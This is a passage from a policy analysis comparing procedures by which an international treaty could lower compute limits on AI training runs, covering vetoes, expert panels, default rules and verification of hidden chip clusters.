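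*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and two colleagues at MIRI, has the most detailed procedure. They want to stop anyone from building AI far beyond human ability until it is safe. Their draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22 FLOP.

A technical body led by a director-general with a four-year term would administer these limits. An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would oversee it. The council would decide only by consensus, and each member could veto the technical body's decisions.

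The director normally only proposes changes, but can change the FLOP limits at once where "inaction poses a security risk". The change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it, so either the United States or China could bring back the old limits by withholding consent.

The draft doesn't specify whether the director could issue the same order again the next day. A council member could probably stop a repeat order with its general veto over the technical body. Removing the director would be harder, because the council can recall a director only by consensus, and one of its two members might like the new limit.

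The technical body would have much better evidence than outside researchers have now. Before any training run above 10^22 FLOP, its staff would see the code and data, and inspectors from both the United States and China would have to approve the run in writing. Scher and colleagues expect this to keep the body fairly well informed about efficiency gains. They also want to slow those gains by banning much of the research behind them, because they doubt governments could keep lowering the limit indefinitely.

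A lower limit is a problem because smaller groups of chips could reach it. The draft leaves clusters of up to 16 Nvidia H100 chips unmonitored. The authors calculate that 16 of these chips would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, but only 73 days to reach 10^23. If the limit were cut tenfold, keeping the two-year margin would require monitoring any cluster of more than one chip.

Hidden clusters are a problem even at higher limits. Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can reliably find a data centre with about 10,000 H100s, unless someone is concealing it. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre shipping container with no distinctive cooling equipment. At the speed that Scher and colleagues assume, those hundred chips would need more than three years to break a limit of 10^25 FLOP, but less than four months to break one of 10^24. Before agreeing to cut the limit tenfold, governments would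 therefore need to know whether inspectors could enforce the new one, as well as how much efficiency had improved.

### Expert text as the default

*AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) proposes a yearly scientific report. An expert committee of 15 to 20 people, none currently employed by industry or government, would draft the report. A council of 40 governments, elected by the UN General Assembly, would then review it.

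Any government on the council could add a dissenting footnote, but changing the experts' wording would take a two-thirds majority, or 27 of the 40 votes. The council would try to approve the finished report by consensus, but a two-thirds vote would be enough. Morse and colleagues chose this rule partly because a yearly report would not leave time for the kind of consensus the IPCC requires. They point out that the General Assembly also decides its most important questions by a two-thirds majority.

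The experts' text would be the default, so a government that disliked a sentence would need 26 others to change it. However, 14 governments could still block approval of the whole report. The experts could presumably publish a scientific report anyway, but a treaty that used this procedure to set a limit would have to state whether the experts' number took effect without approval.

The UN did not adopt the procedure for its panel, and nobody has tried it on a compute limit.

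### Setting the number with capability tests

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* focuses on how experts would set the compute limit. A panel would meet regularly and track models' performance on a broad set of capability tests. When a model reached a given score with less compute than the previous best, the panel could lower the limit. The paper recommends broad tests over tests for particular dangers because nobody can list every danger in advance. It also recommends a substantial safety margin because the tests are imprecise.

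Suppose the treaty's reference model took 10^25 FLOP to train, and a new model gets the same score with 2 × 10^24. The limit would fall fivefold to match, or to 10^24 with a twofold safety margin.

The panel could do this calculation in an afternoon, but it would first have to choose the tests and the margin, and governments would want a say in the margin. A developer could push the limit too low by tuning a model to the tests, which would make training look more efficient than it was. A developer could also keep the limit too high by holding back an efficient model.

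### One tenfold cut, three procedures

The following hypothetical case applies some of these procedures to a task their designers did not have in mind. A treaty bans training above 10^25 FLOP. About 27 months later, a group of experts estimates that developers can reach the same capability with 10^24 FLOP, and proposes lowering the limit to match. While governments consider the proposal, the compute needed to reach a given capability continues to halve every eight months.

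Under full IPCC rules, governments would commission a report on the evidence and approve its summary, and a separate treaty body would then choose the limit. At the pace of the special report on 1.5 °C, the process would take 34 months even if the treaty body decided on the day of approval. Any government could block the outline, the summary or the final decision, and the years of deadlock over the Seventh Assessment timetable suggest that some would.

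Under a two-thirds voting rule, the experts would put 10^24 in their yearly report, and the council would vote on it about 12 months after work began. The United States and China would have one vote each and could not block the cut without a dozen allies.

The director would issue a thirty-day order lowering the limit to 10^24 immediately. A developer halfway through a run of 5 × 10^24 FLOP would probably have to stop, because the draft requires parties to halt any run they find above the limit. If the council failed to agree within thirty days, the limit would return to 10^25 and the developer could resume. A company that had not yet started could wait a month.

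| | Full IPCC rules | Two-thirds vote | Thirty-day order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | Outline, choice of authors, three rounds of comments, plenary, treaty decision | Expert draft, amendments, vote by 40 governments | Director's order, council decision |
| Months to a lasting decision | 34 or more | About 12 | 1 |
| Who can block the cut | Any government | Any 14 governments | The United States or China |
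| Limit in the meantime | 10^25 | 10^25 | 10^24 |
| Limit if governments block the cut | 10^25 | 10^24 or 10^25, depending on the default | 10^25 |
| How far too high 10^24 is by the final decision | 19 times | 2.8 times | 1.1 times |

The order looks fast partly because the director acts on existing evidence, whereas the other two procedures include the time to write a report. It may also be unsuitable for this case, because efficiency has improved gradually for more than two years and a government could reasonably argue that this is not an emergency. The director would then have to propose the cut in the ordinary way, and either council member could veto it.

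Under a two-thirds rule, the same votes can produce limits that differ by a factor of ten, depending on the default. Suppose 20 governments want the experts' figure of 10^24, 12 want 5 × 10^24 and 8 want to keep the old limit of 10^25. The experts' figure would get 20 votes and an amendment to 5 × 10^24 would get at most 20, so both would fail. If the treaty makes the experts' figure the default, the limit becomes 10^24. If the old limit stays until the council approves another, it remains 10^25.

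### Vetoes over tightening and relaxing

The effect of a government's veto depends on whether it applies to lowering a threshold or raising it. Aarne and Petrie (2025) point out in *Part III* of a series on building rules into AI chips that the most risk-tolerant government effectively decides when every government must agree to a new restriction, while the most cautious one decides when all must agree to lift a restriction.

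The United States and China might still disagree thirty days after the director's order, with one preferring a threshold of 10^25 and the other 10^24. Each row below shows a different default the treaty could set for that case.

| If the council cannot agree | Limit in force | Who gains by refusing to agree |
|---|---|---|
| The old limit returns | 10^25 | The member that wants a looser limit |
| The director's cut stays | 10^24 | The member that wants a stricter limit |
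| A strict fallback applies | 10^23 | Neither |

Aarne and Petrie describe something like the strict fallback, in which chips would run only under rules that every approving government had signed. Each set of rules would expire after, say, three months, and the chips would then lock or switch to a more restrictive baseline. This puts pressure on every government to agree. But a government that had secretly found a way around the rules on its own chips could refuse to sign the next set and disable everyone else's.

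To reduce that danger, they suggest letting a majority of the approving governments extend the current rules. That would not help a council of two, where a majority means both members. If either member could extend the rules alone, the one that wanted the looser limit could keep renewing it.

Keeping the old limit also favours one side, the governments that want a higher one. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examines how governments might raise a limit as the risks came under control, and assumes that models would keep improving under the existing limit until then. So if governments deadlock over raising a limit from 10^24 to 10^25, those in favour can wait about 27 months for efficiency gains to have the same effect.

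### Approving the method and calculating the number

A treaty could split the IPCC's job in two. Every four years, governments would approve a method line by line and by consensus. It would cover how to count training compute, which tests to use and how large a safety margin to add. Between those sessions, experts would apply the method twice a year and publish a new limit, which would take effect without a vote.

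If each calculation took three months, the limit would be 1.3 times too high when it took effect and 2.2 times too high just before the next limit replaced it. Governments would also have to argue about the safety margin before they knew whether it would mean a limit of 10^24 or 2 × 10^24.

Governments could still guess what number a method would produce, so the plenary on the method might be as bitter as one on the number. But it would happen once every four years, and if it failed to reach agreement, the experts would continue under the old method. Governments that disliked that method would then need a consensus to change it.

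The method would also have to handle sudden breakthroughs. The treaty could let experts lower the limit by up to a factor of four a year without government approval. With the compute needed halving every eight months, the normal yearly cut is a factor of 2.8, so routine revisions would stay within the cap. If a breakthrough cut the compute needed tenfold, the experts could lower the limit fourfold immediately, leaving it 2.5 times too high while governments discussed the rest of the cut.

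A method that governments approved four years earlier might also stop measuring the right thing, for instance if developers moved most of their work into a kind of training that the counting rule left out. Experts would then have to publish a number they knew was wrong or go beyond their instructions. A temporary order like the director's would suit this case because it could hold the limit down until governments met to fix the method.

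Stricter instructions would not fully protect governments from abuse. Aarne and Petrie considered whether rules could restrict the content of future rules, and found it hard to express an idea such as "do not disadvantage particular states" in precise technical terms. A method could apply equally to every country and still hurt one whose companies relied on an unusual type of chip.

### Consent to a falling limit

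Governments may refuse to sign a treaty that lets a formula set a limit they cannot reject. Finke raises this problem for a council of experts that could relax a limit. A government might worry more than the council about unemployment and less about AI escaping human control, or be less cautious overall. Such a government would see the council's authority as a loss of sovereignty and be less likely to join.

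The objection is stronger when the formula tightens the limit. If a council refuses to relax a ban, a country is still under the rule it signed, but a falling limit bans training runs that were legal when the country joined. Few governments would hand that decision to a formula in advance. With an eight-month halving time, a limit of 10^25 FLOP would drop in six years to about 2 × 10^22, which sixteen H100s can reach in two weeks of training.

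Scher and colleagues think AI could cause human extinction and expect the compute needed for a given capability to fall by a factor of three each year, yet their draft lets either the United States or China undo a cut to the threshold after a month. They regard both countries as essential to any agreement. Aarne and Petrie also expect major powers to insist on a veto. Without a veto, other governments could band together against a single country, for instance to force it to share its technology.

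A right to withdraw offers governments some protection. Finke recommends four months' notice, about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken, so that members could respond if an outsider began to catch up. But a government that objected to one cut would have to leave the whole treaty. A threat to leave by the United States or China would work much like a veto, because the treaty would probably not survive without them, while Kenya's departure would hardly affect the limit. The formula would therefore bind the countries that train the fewest large models most firmly.

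Governments have accepted majority voting elsewhere, as with adjustments under the Montreal Protocol. Aarne and Petrie think governments might accept it if they could not tell who would end up in the minority, but the United States and China can guess that fairly well.

A more promising answer is to limit how far the formula can lower the threshold. The treaty could let the threshold fall automatically from 10^25 to 10^23 FLOP and require fresh consent for anything lower. If it halved every eight months, it would reach 10^23 after about four years and five months. Each government would know before signing the lowest threshold it was accepting, and it could veto any cut below that. The United States and China might still refuse, but they would be giving up their veto for only a few years.
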